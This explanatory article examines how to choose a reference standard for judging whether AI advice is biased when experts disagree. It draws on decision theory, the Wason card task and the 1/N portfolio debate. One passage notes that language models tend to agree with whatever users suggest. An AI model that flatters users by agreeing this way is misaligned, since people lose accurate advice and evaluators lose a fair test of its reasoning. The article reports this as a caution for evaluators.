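# Choosing a reference standard for judging AI advice when experts disagree

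## What it means to call advice biased

Statisticians and most psychologists use "bias" to mean a systematic departure from a standard in one direction. Advice on investing, medicine or law is biased if, over many cases, it leans to one side of what it should have been, for example toward too much money in shares or too many patients sent to hospital. To detect bias, an evaluator needs a reference standard, which is the answer, rule, range or property used to score the advice. When experts dispute the right answer, as they do on many questions people bring to advisers, the evaluator has to choose a standard before "biased" has a definite meaning.

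Many people now put such questions to large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Gallup found that 18% of American adults who had sought financial guidance in the past year had used AI tools for it (Kemp, *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*). The poll reached 5,075 adults aged 21 and over in March and April 2026 (Morga, 2026, *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice*). About three-quarters of American adults had sought guidance from anyone, so roughly one adult in seven had used AI for it. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites industry surveys that put the share above half, perhaps because they did not limit the question to the past year.

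Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) reports that 34% of American adults use chatbots for at least one health reason, and 25% use them to find out what is causing their symptoms. KFF (2026), a health policy organisation, found that 29% used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. In Britain, JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports that 233 (16.3%) of 1,428 people who had had a legal dispute in the previous two years had asked a chatbot for help with it.

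How good advice is depends on what one compares it with. Taha Choukhmane, a finance professor at MIT, told Vereckey in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* that AI financial advice has no clear benchmarks. He meant that there is no accepted framework for how advice should vary from one kind of person to another, although his own study scores advice against an economic model. Women live longer than men on average and face different income risks, so identical advice might be wrong for one sex, but nobody has settled how much the advice should differ.

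### Bias, noise and single errors

Suppose an adviser answers *n* questions. Write *aᵢ* for the advice on question *i* and *rᵢ* for the reference answer to it. The bias is the average signed gap between the two:

bias = (1/*n*) × Σ (*aᵢ* − *rᵢ*)

*What Does It Mean to be Biased* (Hahn and Harris, 2014) gives the statistical definition of bias, which is the expected value of an estimate minus the true value. A positive result means that the advice is too high on average, and a negative result means that it is too low. With advice, the true value is often in dispute, so the reference answer is used in its place.

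One wrong answer is not a bias. An adviser who recommends 70% in shares where the reference is 60% has made an error of ten percentage points, and from that single case nobody can tell whether the next answer will be too high, too low or right. Noise is different again: it is unsystematic variation in the advice given on the same case. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in an interview with Nesterak, *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, described bias as the average of the errors and noise as their variability. The two add up in a simple way if one squares them. With noise measured as a standard deviation,

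mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose a client of 40 with a steady job asks an adviser how much of her pension money to hold in shares, with the rest in bonds. She asks five times, with nothing changed in between, and the adviser recommends 50%, 55%, 60%, 65% and 70%, an average of 60%. Three evaluators score the adviser against different standards. The first uses the 1/N rule, which divides money equally among the investments on offer, here one fund of shares and one of bonds. The second uses the median recommendation of a panel of financial planners, and the third uses an economic model of saving over a lifetime.

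| Reference standard | Reference answer | Bias | Noise | Mean squared error | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/N rule | 50% | +10 points | 7.1 points | 150 | Too bold |
| Panel of planners | 60% | 0 | 7.1 points | 50 | Correct on average |
| Economic model | 80% | −20 points | 7.1 points | 450 | Too cautious |

The adviser behaved the same way in every row. Danks and London (2017) make the same point about software in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*. They define bias as deviation from a standard and observe that the same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. A self-driving car trained only on Pittsburgh roads may fit Pittsburgh well but still depart from how people drive across the United States. They conclude that anyone who alleges bias has to name the standard.

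The noise column stays the same when the reference changes, because the spread of the five answers does not depend on the reference. Noise can therefore be measured even when nobody knows the right answer. Kahneman recommended that organisations run a "noise audit", in which interchangeable employees all judge the same realistic case and the auditor looks only at how far apart their judgments are. Executives at an insurance company expected their underwriters to differ by about 10%, but in the audit the difference was closer to 55%. Because it measured only the spread, the audit could not show whether the premiums were too high or too low.

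A weakness of the formula is that errors in opposite directions cancel. An adviser who puts young clients 15 points too high and older clients 15 points too low has an average bias of zero over an even mix of the two, despite being systematically wrong about every client. An evaluator therefore has to choose the group of cases as well as the reference standard, since a bias of zero over all clients is weak evidence about the bias for any one kind of client.

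A biased adviser is not always worse than an unbiased one. Hahn and Harris illustrate this with the problem of estimating how common a disease is from a small sample. The proportion of sick people in the sample is an unbiased estimate. An alternative is to assume at first that every proportion is equally likely and then adjust for the sample. If none of ten people is sick, this method gives one in twelve instead of zero. The second estimate is biased towards one half, but its mean squared error is lower on average because it varies less from sample to sample. By the same reasoning, an adviser who gives nearly everybody the same answer may be more accurate than one who tailors each answer to very limited information.

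In everyday speech, calling someone biased is an accusation, usually of favouritism, and philosophers disagree about how much of that meaning to keep. Thomas Kelly, in *Bias: A Philosophical Study*, treats bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that this definition would count as biased a basketball referee who always mistakes one kind of foul for another, equally often for both teams. The reviewer thinks most people would call him merely incompetent. For scoring advice, the statistical sense of bias is the useful one. It implies nothing about motive, and the referee counts as biased in this sense because his mistakes have a pattern that someone could correct for.

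### Why experts disagree

Suppose three competent experts each hold a different one of the three reference answers in the table. One reason they disagree may be a fact that nobody yet knows. The expert at 80% may expect shares to return far more than bonds over the next 25 years, while the expert at 50% expects them to return only a little more. More data could settle this in principle, but data on 25-year returns arrive slowly and the client has to decide now. Medicine has many similar disputes, which a large enough trial would end.

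The experts may also want different things for the client. If one aims for the largest expected pension and another for the smallest chance of a poor old age, they could agree on every forecast and still recommend different portfolios. *Why do experts disagree?* (Deroover, Knight and colleagues, 2022) calls this kind of conflict decisional, as opposed to informational, and gives an example from nutrition. One source warns that coffee is bad for the heart, and another reports that it prevents type 2 diabetes. Both could be true, and the reader still would not know whether to drink coffee.

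No amount of data on coffee can determine how a reader should weigh its effects on the heart against its effects on the pancreas. Similarly, a good questionnaire may establish how much a client dreads a loss, but not whether an adviser ought to go along with that dread when doing so will cost her a third of her pension. Whether this sort of disagreement is a defect depends on what one wants from experts. *Scientific disagreement and uncertainty*, a set of slides from the University of Oslo, describes it as a problem for those who want a value-free decision, but not for those who want the decision to reflect several worldviews.

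Experts who agree on the facts and the aims can still disagree about what an adviser could have worked out from the information available, a remaining source of disagreement that is easier to overlook. Kelly's reviewer gives the example of people who long ago believed that the sun goes round the earth. They were wrong, but they had fitted their belief to the evidence they had. The reviewer takes Kelly to count this as bias because it departs from the truth, and disagrees, holding that the norm that matters is to follow the evidence. Similarly, an adviser might recommend 60% in shares two months before the market halves. A perfectly informed person would have recommended close to zero, so by that standard she was about 60 points too high, but her advice may have been exactly right given the information available on the day.

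Chatbots sharpen this dispute because they often know so little about the user. Vereckey's example of a typical question is where to invest $50 to start and $25 a month after that, with no mention of age, income or debts. One evaluator might score the reply against the best advice for someone about whom only this is known. Another might hold that a competent adviser would have asked for more. Bobbi Rebell, a financial planner whom Morga quotes, takes the second view and complains that AI is "not asking you all the questions." More data can establish what the adviser knew and what a few questions would have revealed, but not which of the two to judge the advice by.

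Experts also disagree for reasons beyond these three. Deroover and colleagues drew on the literature and interviews with experts to list ten, grouped by whether they relate to the informant, the information or the uncertainty of research. Some reflect badly on the expert, such as a lack of competence or a job at a company that profits from one answer, and these give an evaluator good grounds to discount the opinion before using it as a reference. Cases are harder when nobody has done anything wrong, and Deroover and colleagues accept that experts can weigh values in different but equally rational ways.

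### Description, ideal and usable rule

Decision theorists also distinguish three kinds of reference standard. A descriptive standard records what people do. A normative standard is what an agent would do with all the relevant information and unlimited ability to calculate. A prescriptive standard is a rule that a real adviser can follow in the time available.

A line of experiments from the 1960s, which Hahn and Harris review, shows the first two side by side. The experimenter has two bags of poker chips, one with 60% red and 40% blue, the other the reverse, and draws chips from one of them. The participant sees the chips and judges which bag they came from. The ideal judgment is given by Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a belief in light of evidence. If the two bags were equally likely at the start and the sample contains four more red chips than blue, each surplus red chip multiplies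 the odds on the mostly red bag by 1.5 (0.6 divided by 0.4). The odds come to about 5 to 1, a probability of 84%. Participants generally moved in the right direction but stopped short of the figure the rule requires. Researchers named this tendency conservatism, and it is a bias in the strict sense because it departs from a definite reference in a definite direction.

A usable rule for the same task is to back whichever colour is in the majority. If the two bags start out equally likely, this rule picks the same bag as Bayes' rule every time and requires only counting, but it gives no measure of how confident to be. Kahneman's example of a usable rule is the Apgar score, a short checklist for judging a newborn's health, which he credited with removing nearly all the noise among physicians.

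Confusing the three kinds of reference leads to odd conclusions. If most households save too little, an evaluator who uses average behaviour as the reference will find sensible advice biased towards thrift. That finding shows only that the advice differs from common practice, which may be what the client wanted. Choukhmane and colleagues treat people's actual finances, the optimum of an economic model and simple rules of thumb as separate points of comparison. An ideal can also mislead if the evaluator blames an adviser for missing an answer that took a computer and a full set of assumptions to find.

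Bayes' rule is widely accepted as the right ideal for the bags of chips, but in other cases the ideal itself is disputed. Hahn and Harris note that much of the research on how people assign causes to events took its norms from classical statistical methods that now have rivals, and that some social psychologists therefore distrust normative models altogether.

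## Choosing between rival theories of rational choice

In 1966 the psychologist Peter Wason published a puzzle whose ideal answer was later disputed. Participants see four cards showing A, G, 3 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They have to decide which cards to turn over to find out whether this rule is true: if a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other. By classical logic the answer is A and 7, because only a card with an A and a number other than 3 can break the rule. About one participant in ten gives that answer. Most choose A and 3, or A alone.

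For many years psychologists counted the popular choices as errors. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued in 1994 that these choices are sensible if participants are trying to learn as much as possible about whether the 3s depend on the As. Suppose, for example, that a doctor suspects that everyone who eats a certain berry gets a rash. In a town of 10,000 people, 50 have the rash and 20 have eaten the berry, but the doctor can only find out which 20 by asking. A healthy person who had eaten the berry would refute the rule, so a strict logician would question the 9,950 people without a rash. But even if the berry is harmless, only about 20 of them have eaten it, so the doctor could question hundreds without learning much. The doctor would learn more from the 50 people with the rash. If the berry causes the rash, 20 of them have eaten it, and if it is harmless, probably none has.

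Choosing the 3 is therefore a mistake by classical logic and a reasonable step in a search for information.

### The arbitration problem

The psychologists Elqayam and Evans (2011), in *Subtracting “ought” from “is”*, treat the card puzzle as the classic case of the arbitration problem, the difficulty of using empirical evidence to choose between competing normative theories. A normative theory is a theory of how people ought to reason or choose. Logic, probability theory and expected utility theory can each serve as one. According to expected utility theory, people should weight the value of each possible outcome by its probability and choose the option with the highest total.

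Elqayam and Evans begin their argument by noting how common rival norms are. In a memory experiment, a word either was on the list or was not, so nobody disputes what counts as an error. In research on reasoning and decisions, they find it hard to name a task with a single obvious norm, and they observe that rival norms tend to multiply the longer psychologists study a task. Sometimes no theory is even the default. One puzzle is set on an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. A speaker there says "I am a knave, and snow is black." Most participants answer that they cannot tell what the speaker is. Whether they are wrong depends on how one treats paradoxical sentences, and logicians have many systems for that, with little reason to prefer any of them.

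An experiment can count against a description of how people pick cards, because rival descriptions lead to different predictions, but it cannot test norms in this way. If 90% of participants depart from classical logic, its defenders can reply that those participants are wrong. Anyone who cites behaviour in favour of a norm has moved from "is" to "ought", a step that the philosopher David Hume questioned in the eighteenth century. The article's example is the argument that people naturally fear heights, and therefore should not fly in aeroplanes. The conclusion needs a further premise, that people should act on their natural fears, which somebody has to defend. Elqayam and Evans accept that philosophers still argue over whether moving from "is" to "ought" is always a fallacy, but they put the burden of proof on those who do it.

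Elqayam and Evans use the card puzzle to show how inferring a norm from behaviour goes wrong in practice. They read Oaksford and Chater as favouring information theory because it accounts for what the majority chose. Keith Stanovich and Richard West, who study individual differences in reasoning, had argued for classical logic because the ablest participants, perhaps 10 to 20% of the sample, chose A and 7. On this reading, both pairs inferred a norm from behaviour but disagreed about whose behaviour to use. Oaksford and Chater replied that they had never made this argument. Their case for probability theory rests on proofs that people who violate it will accept bets they are certain to lose, and they use the theory to predict behaviour once they have specified a person's goals. Elqayam and Evans welcomed this reply but found it hard to reconcile with what the pair had written earlier about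 good and bad reasoning.

Elqayam and Evans concluded that psychologists who want to understand thinking should stop evaluating it. They made an exception for applied work, because anyone who wants to improve thinking needs a way to tell better from worse. For example, therapists who teach probability theory to problem gamblers have already judged that the gambling is harmful. Elqayam and Evans don't object to this, provided the researchers admit that the value judgement came before the research.

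Scoring advice is applied work in this sense, so the argument does not rule it out. But the argument does undermine the common defence that a reference standard must be right because most advisers, or the most respected ones, follow it.

### Tasks with one answer, and the need for norms

In a reply printed alongside the article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, the psychologist Vittorio Girotto argued against Elqayam and Evans that some tasks have only one defensible reading. One of his examples is an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which people heard a list of 19 men and 20 women and wrongly judged that it contained more men. The other is a choice between two bets. One pays out if share prices rise this year, and the other pays the same amount if share prices rise and inflation falls. Whenever the second bet wins, the first wins too, so nobody who wants the money should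 prefer the second, but some participants in experiments of this form do.

Natalie Gold, Andrew Colman and Briony Pulford added a case from arithmetic. When asked to choose quickly between 96 times 69 cents and 87 times 78 cents, most people take the first, although it comes to $66.24 and the second comes to $67.86. They switch as soon as someone shows them the totals.

These cases refute the idea that norms are always in dispute, but they are simpler than most requests for advice. Robert Sternberg, another respondent, doubted that many important problems have a correct answer, and listed ones that people worry about, such as whether a marriage will end in divorce or a new job will lead to tenure. Still, some parts of such a question can have correct answers. An adviser who miscalculates what a 1% annual fee will cost over 30 years has made an error under every theory of rational choice,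 whatever the right share of equities is. Evaluators can score those parts first and then debate norms only for the rest.

Ulrike Hahn raised a different objection to Elqayam and Evans, arguing that observers need norms even to work out what a person is doing. People usually interpret a puzzling remark in the way that makes the most sense, which philosophers call the principle of charity, and abandon that interpretation only if later evidence contradicts it. Psychologists who applied this principle to their participants found that some apparent biases arose because participants had understood the instructions differently from the experimenter. Theodora Achourioti, Andrew Fugard and Keith Stenning reported that participants in logic experiments sometimes swear when they realise what the experimenter meant.

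The philosopher David Spurrett compared a psychology without norms to a physicist's study of two clocks, one of which runs fast. Both obey the laws of physics, and the physicist would have no way of recording that one tells the wrong time.

Elqayam and Evans answered that psychologists can describe the standards people hold themselves to without endorsing them, just as a study of moral judgement can describe what people think is right without deciding what is right. That seems a fair reply for pure science, but an evaluator of advice cannot use it, because the evaluator has to judge whether the advice is right. Hahn's point about charity is more useful here. A recommendation of 30% in shares may look too cautious until the evaluator learns that the adviser assumed the client would need the money in two years. But charity needs a limit, because an ingenious evaluator could find assumptions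 to excuse almost any recommendation.

### Ways to break the tie

Wesley Buckwalter and Stephen Stich largely agreed with Elqayam and Evans but thought they had underestimated a rival method proposed by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. In Goodman's method, people justify general rules and particular judgements by adjusting each to the other. They drop a rule if it leads to a conclusion they are unwilling to accept, and drop a judgement if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to change. John Rawls applied the method to ethics and called the end state reflective equilibrium.

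In finance, for example, an evaluator might start from the rule that clients should maximise their expected wealth. She then considers a gamble with a 51% chance of doubling a client's pension and a 49% chance of wiping it out. Under the rule, the client should take the gamble, because the expected gain is 2%. She cannot accept that advice, so she amends the rule to give extra weight to large losses. Later she meets a client who won't accept a one-in-a-million risk of losing a dollar for a likely gain of thousands. This time she keeps the rule and rejects the client's intuition.

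In 1981 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued from Goodman's method that people make slips in reasoning but their underlying competence cannot be at fault. To describe that competence, he said, a psychologist would collect the inferences people accept and look for the simplest rules that capture most of them. Someone using Goodman's method to build a normative theory would do the same, so Cohen concluded that the two theories must coincide.

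Buckwalter and Stich objected that almost any set of rules could be in equilibrium for somebody. A gambler who believes that tails is due after a run of heads, and accepts every conclusion that follows, has reached an equilibrium. They also pointed to theories that each person reasons with two systems, one partly learned from the surrounding culture. If those theories are right, there may be no single competence to describe. The method is good at exposing standards that their defenders would reject after considering a few more cases. It helps much less with the three evaluators in the previous section, who preferred 50%, 60% and 80% in shares, because they could all have thought the matter through and still disagree.

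To help choose between rival norms, Stanovich and West looked at how people respond when they understand a problem better. Paul Slovic and Tversky had suggested in 1974 that the better people understand a norm, the more likely they are to accept it. Stanovich used this understanding/acceptance principle as a test. If abler or better informed participants move towards one answer, that is a clue to which norm applies.

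Some results fit the principle well. Suppose a light comes on red 70% of the time and green 30%, in random order, and participants have to guess the next colour. Many guess red about 70% of the time, which makes them right 58% of the time on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Guessing red every time would make them right 70% of the time. Replying to Elqayam and Evans, Stanovich cited an experiment in which people who had matched their guesses to the frequencies rated always guessing the more frequent outcome as the better strategy once someone described it to them.

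Yet people also accept bad explanations. In a 1970s study, Evans and Wason told participants that one of several common wrong answers to the card puzzle was correct, and every participant confidently agreed. So when people endorse a norm after hearing it explained, they may only have found the explanation plausible. A fair test would have to present the best case for each rival norm.

Cognitive ability is also an uncertain guide. By 2008 Stanovich and West had found several biases that were unrelated to it, and for those the test cannot show which norm is right. Valerie Thompson, who supported Elqayam and Evans, suggested that high scorers may simply be better at understanding the instructions. Stanovich had also conceded in 1999 that inferring what everyone should do from what able people do involved the fallacy in question, and by the time of the exchange he and West no longer used that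 inference to choose norms. The principle still has a modest use for someone evaluating advice. If planners abandon a recommendation as soon as someone explains the arithmetic behind the alternative, the recommendation was probably a mistake, but if they fully understand the alternative and still reject it, more explanation will not resolve the disagreement.

A third proposal is to prefer whichever norm leads to success in the world. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz set out its logic in a reply to Elqayam and Evans. If people accept a basic goal, and research shows that a certain method is the best means to it, they have a reason to use that method. This involves no fallacy, because the "ought" was already in the goal. Schurz proposes truth as a basic goal in reasoning, meaning as many true beliefs and as few false ones as possible.

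Elqayam and Evans accept this structure for applied work. They distinguish an instruction such as "take the second exit", which is good advice for anyone who wants to reach a certain place, from an unconditional judgement such as "poverty should not exist". They doubt that truth is the basic goal because human memory, for example, discards most of what it records and seems to work better as a result.

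Success is the most useful of the three tie-breakers where people agree on the goal. However, it does not help people decide what the goal should be, so experts who want different things for the client will still disagree.

### Coherence and correspondence

These disputes stem from a choice between two general standards for evaluating judgements, coherence and correspondence. Coherence is agreement with the axioms of a normative theory, which mostly require that a person's judgements fit together. Correspondence is agreement with the facts.

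Under the familiar axiom of transitivity, someone who prefers fund X to fund Y, and Y to Z, should prefer X to Z. Suppose a client has the first two preferences but prefers Z to X, and will pay $10 to exchange any fund for one she likes better. Starting with X, she pays to swap it for Z, then Z for Y, then Y for X. She now holds the fund she started with and is $30 poorer. Decision theorists call such a person a money pump. Stanovich relied on this argument when he told Elqayam and Evans that the axioms of probability and utility are part of what it takes to achieve one's goals, not a separate ideal.

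A practical advantage of coherence is that an evaluator can test for it without knowing the right answer. Under Bayes' rule, for instance, the order in which a person hears the evidence doesn't affect their final belief. But Elqayam and Evans note that people tend to give extra weight to what they heard first or last. A researcher can detect this in a mock trial without knowing whether the defendant was guilty. Experiments on incoherence in language models rely on the same advantage.

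A coherence test cannot detect false beliefs that are consistent with one another. An adviser who says every January that shares have a 90% chance of rising and a 10% chance of not rising satisfies the axioms. If shares in fact rise in 70% of years, she is 20 percentage points too optimistic, and only comparing her forecasts with the record will show this.

Judging advice by its correspondence with the facts also has limits. A good record does not show whether an adviser reasoned well or was lucky, and a forecast about the next 25 years cannot be checked yet. If an adviser recommends X over Y in the morning and Y over X in the afternoon, one of the two recommendations will turn out to be right, so a check on outcomes could give her credit for half her advice and miss the contradiction.

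The arbitration problem also arises within each approach. An evaluator who tests coherence has to decide which axioms to impose, and one who tests correspondence has to decide which facts matter and how to weigh different kinds of error.

### Biases where there are none

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued since the early 1990s that many textbook biases come from a poor choice of norm. In 2018 he called the tendency to see biases where there are none the "bias bias". His own standard is ecological rationality, the fit between a simple rule and the environment where people use it. One defence of dividing money equally among investments relies on this standard.

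Intuitions about coin tosses are a good test of the charge. Many people feel that three heads in a row (HHH) is less likely than two heads followed by a tail (HHT). Each has a probability of one in eight in three tosses of a fair coin, so researchers classed the feeling as a bias. In 2009 Hahn and Paul Warren argued that the feeling looks different if one considers that people see random events in short stretches of a longer series. Four tosses are enough to show the effect.

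| Pattern | Four-toss series that contain it | Chance of seeing it at least once | Average number of appearances | Average wait in a long series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHH | HHHH, HHHT, THHH | 3 in 16 | 0.25 | 14 tosses |
| HHT | HHHT, HHTH, HHTT, THHT | 4 in 16 | 0.25 | 8 tosses |

HHH and HHT appear equally often on average, but HHH tends to come in clumps. The series HHHH contains it twice, for example, so fewer series contain it at all. A person who watches short runs of tosses is therefore more likely to see HHT at least once than HHH, and will wait less time for it on average. If people are judging which pattern they are more likely to see in a short run, their intuition is correct.

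The defenders of research on heuristics and biases, which Kahneman and Tversky began, can answer part of this well. After two heads, the next toss is still equally likely to be a head or a tail. A gambler who pays extra to bet on tails will lose money over time, even if the belief that tails is more likely has a reasonable origin. Yanlong Sun and Hongbin Wang, who study the waiting times and replied to Elqayam and Evans, agree that the gambler may still be wrong despite the mathematics. The same person may be right about the patterns but wrong about the bet, so a researcher reporting a bias has to show which question the participant was answering.

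In Girotto's example of the two tickets, choosing the worse ticket is hard to reinterpret as rational, because the participant gives up a chance of winning for nothing. Stanovich wrote that participants in his laboratory make what he and his colleagues "unabashedly call – errors."

Gigerenzer's position also faces the arbitration problem. Steven Hrotic, an anthropologist, pointed out that Gigerenzer had replaced one norm with another, since he plainly thinks that people ought to solve problems with a reasonable amount of effort. Elqayam and Evans at first described ecological rationality as free of norms, but changed their minds after reading the replies. The charge of bias bias therefore has to be established case by case. It is persuasive for the coin patterns, where the critics can name a sensible question that people are answering correctly, but weak for the tickets, where nobody has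 found such a question.

### The same dispute in tests of language models

Researchers testing language models for cognitive biases have often reused the old tasks along with their answer keys. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2023), Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave an early OpenAI model classic problems, including Wason's cards. It did as well as people or better on many of them, but small changes to the wording made its answers much worse. Olivia Macmillan-Scott and Mirco Musolesi tested seven models on similar tasks in *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* (2024). They counted an agent as rational if it reasoned by the rules of logic and probability, and found that the models often made different kinds of mistakes from people.

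Such a definition helpfully identifies the norm in use but gives readers no reason to prefer it to its rivals. If a model picks A and 3, an evaluator using Wason's key will record a bias, while one who follows Oaksford and Chater may record a sensible search for information. The finding that small changes in wording alter a model's answers depends less on the choice of norm, provided the changes really are irrelevant to the problem.

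Some of the tie-breakers also work less well for models than for people. A model's training data very probably includes Wason's puzzle and its standard solution, so a correct answer may come from memory. Asking a model whether it accepts a norm after an explanation is a weak test, because language models tend to agree with what their users suggest, as Evans and Wason's participants did.

The philosopher Jonathan Weinberg doubted that researchers could give up norms, as Elqayam and Evans wanted them to. He recommended that researchers state their evaluative commitments openly so that others can dispute them. Evans had long urged psychologists to report what participants did, not only how many were correct. In a study of probability problems, he and his colleagues found several wrong answers, each suggesting a different way of thinking, but most later authors looked only at whether people had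 reached the right one. Reporting the actual answers would also suit tests of AI advice. If an evaluator records that a chatbot recommended 60% in shares, a critic who prefers a reference answer of 50% or 80% can rescore the advice. The critic could not do this if the evaluator published only a count of biased answers.

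## Equal division or optimised weights: the 1/N dispute

Finance has a long-running dispute between an ideal and a simple rule for dividing money among investments. The ideal is mean-variance optimisation, which finds the portfolio with the highest expected return for a given level of risk. The economist Harry Markowitz published it in 1952 and later won a Nobel prize for it. The simple rule is 1/N, which divides the money equally among N investments. A version of it appears in the Babylonian Talmud, where Rabbi Issac bar Aha recommends keeping a third of one's wealth in land, a third in merchandise and a third ready to hand.

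If Markowitz's method is the right reference standard, an adviser who recommends equal division is usually making a mistake. But since the 1970s, researchers have repeatedly found that investors who estimated the method's inputs from past returns would have done no better than with 1/N, and often much worse.

### How optimisation sets the weights

The method needs an expected excess return for each asset, meaning its expected return minus the rate on a risk-free asset such as a Treasury bill. It also needs the variance of each asset's return and the covariance of each pair, which measures how far the two move together. Write μ for the list of expected excess returns and Σ for the table of variances and covariances. Let *x* be the fractions of wealth that the investor puts in the risky assets, with the rest in the risk-free one. The investor chooses *x* to maximise

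*x*′μ − (γ/2) *x*′Σ*x*

Here *x*′μ is the portfolio's expected excess return, *x*′Σ*x* is its variance, and γ measures how much the investor dislikes risk. At the maximum, holding slightly more of any asset adds as much in expected return as it costs in risk, so μ = γΣ*x*. Solving for *x* gives

*x* = (1/γ) Σ⁻¹μ

where Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of Σ, the matrix equivalent of dividing by it. To express the holdings as shares of the risky part of the portfolio, divide each by their total:

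*w* = Σ⁻¹μ / (1′Σ⁻¹μ)

The 1 stands for a column of ones, so the denominator adds up the entries of the numerator. Since γ cancels out, cautious and bold investors should hold the same mix of risky assets and differ only in how much they keep in the risk-free asset.

This mix has the highest possible Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of that return. For example, a portfolio that beats Treasury bills by 6% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 15%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.4.

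For two assets with the same volatility (standard deviation of returns) and a correlation of ρ, the formula gives weights proportional to μ₁ − ρμ₂ and μ₂ − ρμ₁, where μ₁ and μ₂ are the assets' expected returns. When ρ is close to 1, both expressions are small differences between much larger numbers, so a slight change in either expected return can change the weights drastically.

### What a one-point error does

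*1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006) gives an extreme example. Two assets both have a true expected return of 8% and a volatility of 20%, and their correlation is 0.99. Nothing distinguishes them, so the best mix is 50/50. Suppose the investor estimates the first asset's expected return at 9% and gets everything else right. With a risk-free rate of zero, the optimised weights are proportional to 9 − 0.99 × 8 = 1.08 and 8 − 0.99 × 9 = −0.91. Dividing each by their sum, 0.17, gives weights of 635% and −535%. The negative weight means that the investor borrows the second asset, sells it (a short sale) and uses the money to buy more of the first.

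| | Equal division | Optimised with the wrong input |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 50% and 50% | 635% and −535% |
| Expected return, by the investor's estimates | 8.5% | 14.4% |
| True expected return | 8% | 8% |
| Volatility | 19.9% | 25.9% |
| Sharpe ratio, by the investor's estimates | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| True Sharpe ratio | 0.40 | 0.31 |

The investor expects a much better portfolio than equal division and gets a worse one, with the same return and more risk.

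Estimation error is the gap between the true inputs and the values estimated from limited data. An error of one percentage point is not unusual. With ten years of returns on these two assets, the difference between their average returns would have a standard error of about 0.9 points. The damage depends on the correlation between the assets. If the correlation were 0.5 instead of 0.99, the same error would lead to weights of 59% and 41%, and the Sharpe ratio would hardly change.

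Richard Michaud, who later joined the argument over 1/N, described optimisation in 1989 as "error maximisation". An optimiser puts the most money in assets with high estimated returns, which are disproportionately the ones whose returns the investor has overestimated. The number of estimates also grows quickly with the number of assets. With 25 assets, an investor has to estimate 25 expected returns, 25 variances and 300 covariances, while 1/N requires no estimates.

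### Fourteen models against equal division

Both sides of the dispute cite the published version of the study, *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009). DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal tested 14 models of portfolio choice on seven sets of monthly returns, including US industries, national stock indexes and US shares grouped by company size and ratio of book value to price. The models included Markowitz's original method and several that other researchers had designed to limit estimation error. Some of these pulled extreme estimates towards a common value, some banned short sales, and some ignored expected returns and minimised variance.

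For each model, the researchers estimated the inputs from the previous 120 months, computed the weights, and recorded the following month's return. They then moved the window forward a month and repeated the process. They compared the results with 1/N on the Sharpe ratio, the certainty-equivalent return (the risk-free rate an investor would accept in place of the risky portfolio), and turnover (the amount of trading each model required).

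No model was consistently better than 1/N on any of the three measures. The monthly Sharpe ratios in DeMiguel and colleagues' 2006 draft show how the gains from optimisation were lost.

| Data | Best weights, chosen with hindsight | 1/N | Markowitz's method, using past data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sectors of the S&P 500 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| National stock indexes | 0.21 | 0.13 | −0.07 |
| US shares by size and book value, with four factor portfolios | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

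Optimisation with hindsight would have doubled or tripled the Sharpe ratio of 1/N in two of these three datasets, but without hindsight it did worse than 1/N in all three. Among the 14 models, those that limited short sales and used only covariances, ignoring expected returns, did relatively well, which suggests that expected returns are the hardest input to estimate.

DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated how much data Markowitz's method needs. In the simplest case, where the investor knows the covariances but has to estimate the expected returns, 1/N does better on average if

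S*² − S₁/ₙ² < N/M

S* is the monthly Sharpe ratio of the true best portfolio, S₁/ₙ is that of equal division, N is the number of assets and M is the number of months of data. The left side measures how much someone who knew the true expected returns could gain by optimising. The right side measures the performance lost by having to estimate those returns, which rises with N and falls with M.

For the US stock market, DeMiguel and colleagues set the two Sharpe ratios at 0.15 and 0.12. With 25 assets, the method then needs 25 / (0.0225 − 0.0144), or about 3,086 months of data, close to the paper's figure of around 3,000 months (250 years). For 50 assets, the paper gives about 6,000 months.

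These figures depend heavily on the two Sharpe ratios. If they are 0.40 and 0.20, as they roughly were for the S&P sectors, optimisation with 25 assets requires a little over 200 months of data. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer writes in *Risk Savvy* that with 50 funds, optimisation needs about 500 years of data to beat 1/N. In the 2006 draft, the requirement for 50 assets under the more favourable Sharpe ratios is about 600 months, or 50 years.

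DeMiguel and colleagues used 1/N as a benchmark that any more complicated method should beat, because it takes almost no effort to follow and real investors use it. They wrote that they did not mean to advocate it as a strategy. Their result is stronger evidence against particular ways of estimating the optimum than it is for equal division, since a portfolio can beat a badly estimated optimum and still be far from the true one.

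### The case for better inputs

Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, blamed the short rolling samples, because averages over five or ten years often make implausible forecasts. The blog post *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy* repeats one of their examples. In February 2009, after the financial crisis, the S&P 500 had returned −5.66% over the previous 60 months and a major bond index about 3%. Using those figures as forecasts means expecting shares to be riskier than bonds and also to lose money, which no investor who held shares could have believed. When Kritzman and colleagues used longer samples, or assumed simple but plausible expected returns, the optimised portfolios outperformed 1/N.

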